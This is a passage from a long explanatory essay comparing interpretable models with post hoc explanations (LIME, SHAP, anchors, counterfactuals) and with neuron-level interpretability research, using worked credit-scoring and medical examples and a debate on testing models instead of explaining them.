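A scoring system adds up whole-number points. Doctors have written hundreds of such systems by hand, but an algorithm can also choose the points. One algorithm, RiskSLIM, chooses whole numbers from −10 to 10 to minimise prediction error plus a penalty for each input used. The table shows an invented score for the bank, applied to one customer.

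| Fact about the applicant | Points available | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3 | −3 |
| Two or more late payments in the past year | +2 | +2 |
| Debts above 40 per cent of income | +1 | +1 |
| Three or more credit applications in the past three months | +1 | 0 |
| Oldest account open for more than five years | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | −1 |

The logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts the total into a probability. A total of −1 gives 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent. If the bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent, it refuses this applicant. If the applicant then proves that the late payments were a recording error, the total drops to −3 and the estimate drops to about 5 per cent. A loan officer can do this on paper and can see that the score leaves out savings.

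The score is crude about debt. An applicant whose debts are 41 per cent of income gets a point, and one at 39 per cent does not. A generalised additive model replaces each line of the score with a curve:

total = starting value + *f*₁(late payments) + *f*₂(debt ratio) + *f*₃(applications) + …

Training determines the shape of each curve. The debt curve might be flat up to 30 per cent, climb until 50 per cent and then level off. Anyone can plot the curve and see how much an applicant's debts added to the total. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records was of this type.

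A basic additive model only adds its curves together, so it cannot capture that heavy debt is more dangerous for people with irregular incomes. Developers can add terms for pairs of inputs, which a person can view as a contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that in practice these maps are often too irregular to interpret or to check against what experts know, including those from the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive method. Koike restricted each map to a simple shape. On six benchmarks, the restricted models matched the accuracy of standard additive models and were slightly less accurate than models with unrestricted pairs. So even models that researchers class as interpretable vary in how readable they are, and additive models get some of their accuracy from their least readable parts.

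### Why an accurate simple model might exist

A constraint can never lower the best achievable training error. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, puts this in terms of sets. Let *H* be all the models a developer could train and *H*_C the ones that count as interpretable. Since every model in *H*_C is also in *H*,

lowest error in *H*_C ≥ lowest error in *H*

The difference is the accuracy lost by requiring the model to be interpretable. It is negligible if *H*_C contains a model whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest.

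Rudin expects that an accurate simple model will often exist, because limited data often leave a large Rashomon set of about equally accurate models. If these models are varied enough, some of them are probably close to a simpler function, which will then be nearly as accurate. The argument depends only on the data being too limited to show that a complicated model is better, so it can hold even if the world is not simple.

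Rudin offers this as a reason to look for simple models, not as proof that they exist. A larger ε admits many simple models that a smaller one would exclude, and statistics cannot determine how much extra error a hospital should accept. A Rashomon set can also be large without any known readable member. All ten of the eye-disease models that D'Amour and colleagues trained, for example, were unreadable neural networks. A developer has to search for a readable model on each new problem, and the search can take more computing time and expert knowledge than training a black box.

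### The evidence from tables of records

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. The claim is strongest for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact such as income or age. On the Broward County records, the three-rule list and COMPAS had similar accuracy and similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

That result shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret product, but it is weaker evidence about complicated models than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore does not test the rule list against the best machine learning methods. For that, Rudin relies on other studies, in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted rearrest about equally well.

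In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable additive model and won a prize. On FICO's data, the interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2 per cent of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792, which means the network correctly ranked about six more of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. But logistic regression was the only interpretable model in the comparison. It gives each input a single weight, so unless someone prepares the inputs carefully, it misses curved relationships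 that an additive model would find. The best interpretable model could therefore lose less accuracy than logistic regression did at this lender.

The readable model was not fair either. Alcarva measured fairness partly by a disparate-impact ratio, which compares how often a disadvantaged group and other applicants get the favourable result, with 1 meaning equally often. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the network. After an adjustment to reduce the disparity, one model had a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, both higher than those of the unadjusted logistic regression. A lender that chose the simplest model for its customers' sake could therefore have served them worse.

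The broadest comparison comes from a benchmark of 51 datasets that *TabArena* (2025) introduced and its maintainers keep up to date. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the standings from October 2026, when the benchmark had results for 99 methods. The company they work for built one of those methods, but none of the four in the table below.

The benchmark ranks methods by Elo, a rating system used in chess. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000, and according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91 per cent of comparisons. For each method, the benchmark also reports how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, averaged over all the datasets.

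| Method | How readable it is | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Readable if it has few inputs | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM, an additive model with pairs | Readable in part | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees | Not readable | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model | Not readable | 1,957 | 4.4% |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against LightGBM. LightGBM's 157-point lead means it would beat EBM on about 71 per cent of datasets, but usually not by much. If the gaps in the last column were the same on every dataset, EBM's error would be only about 4 per cent higher than LightGBM's. The linear model does much worse, so a developer's choice of readable model matters a great deal.

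The claim is weaker against tabular foundation models, which did not exist when Rudin was writing. Developers train these networks in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The trained network then takes a new dataset's records as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Conventional neural networks and boosted trees such as LightGBM held the top places in the benchmark's first standings, from June 2025, but tabular foundation models held them by October 2026. By the same rough calculation, EBM's error would be about 20 per cent higher than Kumo-Tabular's. If error means 1 − AUC, that is roughly the difference between an AUC of 0.80 and one of 0.83.

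A particular bank cannot tell from these averages how much accuracy it would lose. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) argues that aggregate rankings hide the strengths of individual models, and EBM may do better on some datasets than its average suggests. The test cases also resemble the training cases more closely than a bank's future customers will resemble its past ones. Cheng and colleagues report results from a second benchmark, BeyondArena, whose 142 datasets include some that test models on later periods or on new groups. Linear models were again far behind, but the standings did not include EBM. It is still unclear how well additive models compete under those more realistic conditions.

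Some researchers are trying to close the accuracy gap by improving interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs the curves of an additive model in a single pass. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network designed to be interpretable beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. The network matched the black boxes on some datasets and did slightly worse than boosted trees on another.

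### Images

The methods that work for tables do not carry over to images, because few people would understand a rule about the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in accuracy on images, and proposes building readable steps into them. One design picks out small patches of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with the prototypes for each species, and adds up the weighted similarities to give each species a score. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

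The network uses the prototypes to make its prediction, so they are not a post hoc explanation. But ordinary network layers calculate the similarities, so a birdwatcher can see that the network matched a bird's head to a prototype without knowing whether the match was based on the beak, the colouring or the background.

A concept bottleneck model bases its predictions on named concepts instead of patches. A model for tumours might first estimate whether the scan shows an irregular border and other such features, then calculate the risk of cancer as a weighted sum of those estimates. A doctor who disagrees about the border can change that estimate and see how the risk changes. Developers need labels for the concepts as well as the outcome to train such a model.

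### Steerling-8B and the cost for language models

In Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues extended the concept bottleneck to a language model with about eight billion adjustable numbers. Their software first extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents. The concepts range from broad subjects to matters of style such as sarcasm. A second program then labelled over a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of training text with the concepts in each passage.

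The first part of Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. The concept module then splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each named concept has its own learned list of numbers, and the first part is a weighted sum of these lists. The second part is the same kind of sum for unnamed concepts, which the model learned without labels. The third part, the residual, is whatever remains. The model's last step is linear, so the score for each possible next token splits into the same three parts. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, and a user can see how much each one raised or lowered the score. The user can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the text changes.

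The split is always exact because the residual makes up any difference, so it would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. Its value as an explanation depends on how small the residual is and whether the labels are right. After the main stages of training, concepts accounted for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a score. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of the output passes through concepts that a person could look up. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because the version without it was noticeably less capable, which is evidence that complete readability makes a model less capable.

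The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The effect shown for the concept would be correct, but the user would misunderstand what had caused the output. They used several training techniques to discourage this problem, known as concept leakage, but do not claim to have eliminated it. They also do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The transformer layers that determine which concepts are active are as hard to read as those of any other language model.

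To measure the loss of accuracy, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using amounts of computing power that varied a thousandfold. They describe the loss as a small, fixed offset in the curve of error against computing power, not a penalty that grows with scale. In conventional language models, which write one token after another, error fell in proportion to compute^(−0.060) without the module and compute^(−0.070) with it. Taken at face value, models with the module improve faster, but Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the smallest models, which the module handicapped because it made up most of their adjustable numbers. The results are reasonable evidence against a growing penalty within the range tested, but an uncertain guide to models far larger than Steerling-8B.

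Steerling-8B scored below the average of six older open models of similar size, which other developers had trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. The other models ranged from 48.2 to 67.3 per cent and averaged 57.8, so its score was about 10 per cent lower in relative terms. The gap was wider after further training to follow instructions. That version averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, against 45.4 for five comparable models, or about 26 per cent lower.

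The models differed in their data and training methods as well as in computing power, so nobody can tell from these scores whether the concept module explains the whole gap or almost none of it. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in showing that the module barely reduces accuracy, and it designed the interpretability measures that its own model did well on. A better test would be to train a second eight-billion-parameter model on the same data with the same computing power but without the module.

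### What would settle the cost in a given use

A bank could run that kind of controlled comparison much more cheaply. It would train the best readable model and the best unreadable one it can find on the same records, with the same inputs and equal tuning effort. The readable candidates should include scoring systems and additive models as well as logistic regression, and the unreadable ones should include a tabular foundation model. The bank should test the models on applicants from a later period than those in the training data. It should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because a small difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

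The comparison should report how many defaulters each model would accept, and how many reliable customers it would turn away, at the threshold the bank uses. A difference in AUC of 0.058 does not determine how many more loans will go bad.

Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A stricter proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The reporting rule looks easier to apply, since regulators enforcing a ban would have to decide how similar two models' performance must be to count as equal and how hard a company must search for an alternative.

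Even a careful comparison on past records can misstate how much accuracy is lost by using an understandable model, because a model may score well on those records by learning patterns that lead to bad advice. If a hospital corrected the asthma weight in its pneumonia model, the model's measured accuracy would fall, but its advice would be safer. Fazelpour argues more generally that a less accurate model need not lead people to make less accurate decisions. A doctor who can see that a score leaves out a patient's kidney disease may allow for it, and so do better with the score than with a more accurate black box. To find out whether doctors actually do this, researchers would have to give them each kind of model for similar patients and compare their decisions.

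## The case for explaining an accurate model after training

Until someone compares how doctors decide when using each kind of model, a hospital has to choose between them by their measured accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a hospital screens 100,000 people a year, of whom 1,000 have cancer. With the same number of false alarms, a readable model finds 850 of the cancers and a black box finds 870. If the hospital chooses the readable model, 20 more people go undiagnosed every year, and a doctor's ability to follow the model's arithmetic doesn't help them. Similarly, a lender that gives up accuracy for readability makes more bad loans and turns away more people who would have repaid.

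Supporters of post hoc explanation therefore want developers to train the most accurate model they can and explain it afterwards. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the observation that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, criticize the methods but agree that they are appealing because they work on any model, so nobody has to sacrifice accuracy. Sometimes AI can't be used at all without an explanation. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes opacity as a legal barrier to using AI in mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

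Most of the methods explain one output at a time, so Rudin's objection to explanations of a whole model does not rule them out.

### Four ways to explain one refusal

An invented model with only two inputs lets readers check what each method produces. Half of the bank's past applicants have recent late payments, half have high debts, and neither problem makes the other more likely. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20 per cent.

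| Late payments | High debts | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% |
| Yes | No | 12% |
| No | Yes | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | 40% |

The bank refuses an applicant who has both problems. Anyone can read a four-row table without an explanation method, but a real model might have 30 inputs and far too many combinations to list.

**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple formula around a single case. It works as follows:

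1. Divide the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words in a document or the patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the case, each with some parts removed at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula with only a few inputs to the recorded outputs.

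The fifth step finds the simple formula *g* that minimises Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where *z* is a copy, *π*(*z*) is its weight and *f* is the black box. The bank's example has only four possible copies. If each removed problem halves a copy's weight, the best formula adds 24 percentage points for late payments and 20 for high debts. It puts the applicant's risk at about 37 per cent instead of the black box's 40, because a linear formula cannot represent the extra risk from having both problems at once. If all four copies have equal weight, the attributions fall to 20 and 16, so the explanation depends partly on how the user sets the weights.

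LIME can expose faults that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right about 94 per cent of the held-back posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The held-back posts contained the word too, so the test score did not reveal the fault.

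Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is very nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the user the result. In the bank's example, a user would learn that the formula misses the model's estimate by almost three points.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee wanted attributions that always add up to the model's output. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The attribution of input *i* is

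φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that does not include *i*, and the sum covers every such set. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in *S* are known. With two inputs, both fractions equal ½.

If the bank knows nothing about the applicant, the average estimate is (4 + 12 + 8 + 40)/4 = 16 per cent. If it knows only about the late payments, the average is (12 + 40)/2 = 26 per cent, and if it knows only about the debts, the average is (8 + 40)/2 = 24 per cent. Each input's attribution is the average of what it adds to the estimate when it is introduced first and when it is introduced second.

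| Order in which the bank learns the facts | Added by late payments | Added by high debts |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 26 − 16 = 10 | 40 − 26 = 14 |
| High debts first | 40 − 24 = 16 | 24 − 16 = 8 |
| Average (the SHAP attribution) | 13 | 11 |

The starting value of 16 plus 13 and 11 gives exactly 40. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent input get no credit, and that an input's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs. They show that, among methods that add up one score per input, only the Shapley formula has all three properties.

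The theorem makes SHAP less arbitrary than LIME, but it doesn't define what it means for an input to be unknown. The calculation above averages over past applicants. A bank could instead compare the applicant with someone who has neither problem, and the same formula would then give 20 points to late payments and 16 to debts, on top of a starting value of 4. Thirty inputs have about a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample instead of computing them exactly.

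A loan officer cannot tell from a list of attributions which other applicants the model would treat the same way. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin propose judging an explanation by how often people think they can predict the model from it, how accurate those predictions are and how much effort they take. They then developed a method that produces if-then rules called anchors. *Anchors* defines an anchor as a rule that is nearly sufficient for the model's decision, whatever the other inputs are.

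A rule's coverage is the share of cases that match it, and its precision is the share of those cases in which the model makes the same decision. The rule "late payments" covers half of the bank's applicants, but the model refuses only half of those, so its precision is 50 per cent. The rule "late payments and high debts" covers a quarter of applicants and has a precision of 100 per cent. If a model with 30 inputs refused 98 per cent of applicants who met both conditions, an applicant who met them would learn that the other 28 facts rarely change the decision for people like them.

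Britain's Alan Turing Institute lists several practical limits to explaining a model with rules. Software has to cut continuous inputs such as income into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. Checking a rule's precision takes many runs of the model, and a complicated model may have no rule that is precise enough.

**Counterfactual explanations.** *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that a decision can be explained to the people it affects without showing them the inside of the model. In one example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have made the loan if their income had been £45,000. This statement mentions only facts about the applicant and the decision, so the applicant can understand it without knowing the model's internal numbers, and the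 bank reveals little of its formula.

To find such a statement, software looks for the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the decision:

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′) subject to decision(*x*′) ≠ decision(*x*)

where *x* is the applicant's actual record and *x*′ is the altered one. Someone has to decide what counts as small, because there is no natural way to compare £15,000 of income with two fewer late payments. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to the circumstances and suggest offering several different counterfactuals, taking into account what the person is able to change.

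In the bank's example, the applicant's risk would be 8 per cent without the late payments and 12 per cent without the high debts, so fixing either problem would be enough. Someone reading the SHAP attributions could easily conclude that clearing up the late payments would not be enough, because subtracting their 13 points from 40 leaves 27, which is still above the threshold. The attributions are correct, but they show how much each input contributed to the estimate, and they don't show what the estimate would be if an input changed.

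A counterfactual explanation is also easy to check, since anyone with access to the model can enter the altered record and see whether the decision changes. It can be true even when the model's reasoning is absurd. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. The counterfactual "if they were not a Capricorn, I would trust them less" correctly describes the belief and exposes how bad the reason is. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or change the next one, and they argue that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. Their argument is most convincing for changing the next decision. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need to know everything that counted against them, and a single counterfactual mentions only the inputs it alters.

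### How much of a model its explanations convey

Each of these methods can produce a correct statement about one applicant, but it is harder to tell how much they reveal about the model as a whole. Günther and colleagues prove that they can reveal very little when the model's complexity is not limited. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much they reveal about real models in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

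They used 13 real datasets, 9 artificial ones and four types of black box, including random forests and neural networks. For SHAP, they computed attributions for many training cases, then averaged each input's attributions within narrow bands of its values. This gave a curve for each input, such as the average attribution of income at each level of income. To predict a new case, they read one value off each curve and added the values to a constant. They did no further fitting, so the rebuilt predictor could not learn anything missing from the explanations. When they shuffled the values along each curve, the predictions became worse than guessing the same value for every case, which confirms that the test depends on what the explanations contain.

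They treated LIME the same way and also tested two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence sets one input to a given value for everyone and averages the model's outputs. Accumulated local effects adds up the changes in output as an input moves in small steps. The table shows how well each predictor ranked the actual outcomes.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four types) | 0.917 |
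| Additive model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view. The black box was more accurate than the readable additive model, and its SHAP curves showed almost as much about the outcome as the additive model did. A hospital could apparently use the black box and still give its doctors nearly everything they would have learned from the additive model.

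However, like any basic additive model, the curves leave out interactions, such as the extra risk from having late payments and high debts together. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap in accuracy between the rebuilt predictors and the black box to those interactions. The explanations therefore omit the part of the black box that is the reason for preferring it. If a doctor asks why the black box disagrees with the additive model about a patient, these curves will often not contain the answer.

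Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could still predict outcomes well, for the wrong reasons. The SHAP curves accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the black box's own outputs, and the LIME curves for 54 per cent. LIME's figure was lower partly because its fitting procedure shrinks the weights, and rescaling its curves raised the figure to 76 per cent.

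In reply to the worry about faithfulness, they prove that partial dependence curves are the best possible additive summary of a model if its inputs are independent, which inputs in real records seldom are. They estimate that ignoring this loses 1 to 2 per cent of the variation explained, based on artificial data in which the inputs had a correlation of 0.3. On their real datasets, rescaling the partial dependence curves raised the share of variation explained from 70 to 81 per cent, which suggests a considerably larger loss. They also left out one dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly for one type of model that the result dominated the averages.

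The test cannot measure whether a person would understand the explanations, since a method that spread its information over 40 inputs could still score well. The curves also summarise the attributions of hundreds of people, while an applicant receives only their own. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their results do not settle whether people can audit or contest a model's decisions.

### Looking inside a network

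Methods such as SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs. Some researchers instead try to explain neural networks from their internal computations. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, this is difficult because researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but not why it produces the behaviour they see.

The smallest unit researchers study in a trained model is a neuron. In a language model, a neuron uses learned weights to combine the numbers it receives into a single number, called its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by that activation, to a running total that later layers use. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text or a plural subject.

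Early studies found that many neurons responded to more than one feature. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes a list of internal numbers, *x*, from the first one and rewrites it as

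*x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + remainder

Each *d* is a learned pattern that represents a candidate feature, and each *f* is its strength in the current text. There are many more patterns than numbers in *x*, often at least eight times as many, but training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct *x* with nearly all strengths at zero. A researcher then reads the passages in which a feature is strong and names it. This is a post hoc method with the usual weakness that the second model only approximates the first, so the named features don't cover what the network computes with the part of *x* that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

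Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". When the researchers left about 200 neurons working normally and fixed all the others at their average activations, the model's preference for the right verb remained almost unchanged. Explanations using sparse autoencoder features were no shorter. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. The researchers found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step, from city to state, and changed the model's answer by altering them.

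In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the idea of superposition that the essay rejects.

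These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another detected "iy" at first, then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", where those letters are not adjacent. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

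A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers a firmer test. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A separate judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would activate strongly in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, but this is fairly easy because even a rough description would rule out most random text. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, also report that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

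Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, provided independent support. It examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a version of Llama activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact that the model had learned usually meant altering many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

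### From readable parts to a reason for one decision

These findings are strong evidence against Madsen and colleagues' stronger claim, that ordinary training never creates the structures that post hoc methods look for. Training did not reward these networks for having neurons that a person could describe. Some of the language models had further training after learning to predict text, but Arora and colleagues ran their verb experiments on a base model, which had none. Cammarata retrained an image classifier with more modern design choices, without changing its size or its data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99 to 100 per cent. The design changes were meant to help the network learn, so the readability was a side effect. Ordinary training still doesn't guarantee such structure, and the original classifier predicted well without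 much of it.

Other researchers doubt that readable neurons make a network readable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes neurons as mixing several features. It adds that even perfectly readable parts can have misleading connections, because a large weight may link two parts that are never active together. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a position in between. Linsefors expects concepts to share space in the running total between layers but not in the neurons.

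The number of neurons involved is a more practical obstacle to explaining a single decision. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At one second per neuron, a person would need almost 80 hours to examine the neurons the largest model needed for a single token.

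The verb experiment needed only about 200 neurons because the question was much narrower, why the model preferred one word to another. A bank that used a language model to assess loan files could similarly ask which neurons raised the score for "refuse" above the score for "approve". It might find one that responds to missed payments. The bank would still have to confirm that missed payments had activated the neuron in this applicant's case, since a short description of a neuron may not cover everything that activates it. It would also have to work out how the neuron combined with the others, and whether removing the missed payments from the file would change the decision.

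None of these neuron studies tested a model that scores loan applications or diagnoses patients. A credit model made of several hundred decision trees has no neurons, so a bank that wants to explain such a model's refusals after training has to use methods such as SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

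## The case for testing a model instead of explaining it

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these cases to argue that hospitals should judge prediction models the way they judge drugs, by whether they work. On this view, a hospital needs proof that a model is accurate at a defined task, but it doesn't need a readable model or a post hoc explanation.

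### Why London puts results before reasons

London accepts that some experts should be able to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will bear its load, because engineers know most of the causes that matter. Doctors know far fewer of the causes in their field, and plausible explanations have misled them. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

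A doctor's judgement can be as hard to inspect as a model's. A doctor whose patient is older or sicker than the people in a drug trial has to guess how far the results apply, and may be unable to say how they reached the answer. London concludes that a general preference for simpler models would hold software to a standard that doctors often fail to meet, and would harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

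London also interprets the pneumonia case differently from those who cite it against black boxes. The model's low risk estimates for asthmatic patients were correct under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use them to decide whom to send home, because nobody had tested the model for that decision. London adds that a readable model might encourage this mistake, because people who can see its weights may assume they show causes.

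The comparison with drugs has limits. A randomised trial of a drug measures what happens to the patients who take it, while an AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A drug is also the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on how each hospital keeps its records. London's proposals allow for both differences. Hospitals would use a model only for tasks on which it had proved accurate, and developers would test it on data from varied settings. Trials would then compare its effect on patients' health with that of current care, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

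### What could replace a duty to explain

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, and that they can reach those ends without it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes Krishnan's alternatives for three of these ends, each of which calls for separate evidence. Someone who wants reason to believe an output can rely on the model's record of accuracy. Someone worried about discrimination can compare outcomes across groups and correct the model. Someone who disagrees with the model can ask which inputs it used.

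Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, rely on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. A doctor could then be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from an algorithm that nobody can interpret. But Durán and Jongsma ask for expert knowledge and sound research practice, as well as measured accuracy, as evidence of reliability. Buijsman gives the example of software that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The software might do well on a test and still fail this standard, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Someone applying the standard has to know the model's inputs and judge whether they make sense.

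Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that being justified in believing an output differs from being justified in acting on it. For example, a surgeon who trusts the ovarian tumour model's estimate still needs a threshold for operating.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, criticize laws that require explanations. They call post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design", because a second algorithm produces the reasons after the first has made the decision. They compare this with two navy pilots flying one behind the other, where the follower needs the leader's real reason for slowing down, not just an acceptable one. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but blames the distance between the planes, the follower will not slow down at the next cloud, and they may crash.

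Babic and Cohen reject explanation requirements, but they do not accept testing as the replacement. Courts cannot demand that judges report their real motives, since people often do not know them. Babic and Cohen think the law can be stricter with algorithms, because a readable formula shows how the algorithm actually reaches its decisions. They would default to interpretable models unless there is evidence that an opaque one is more suitable. For organ allocation and criminal justice, they would consider insisting on interpretable models even if they were less accurate.

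A later paper, by Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), is closer to London's position. It separates the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that would justify the act. Post hoc methods provide at most the second kind. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

### How testing exposed a faulty sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

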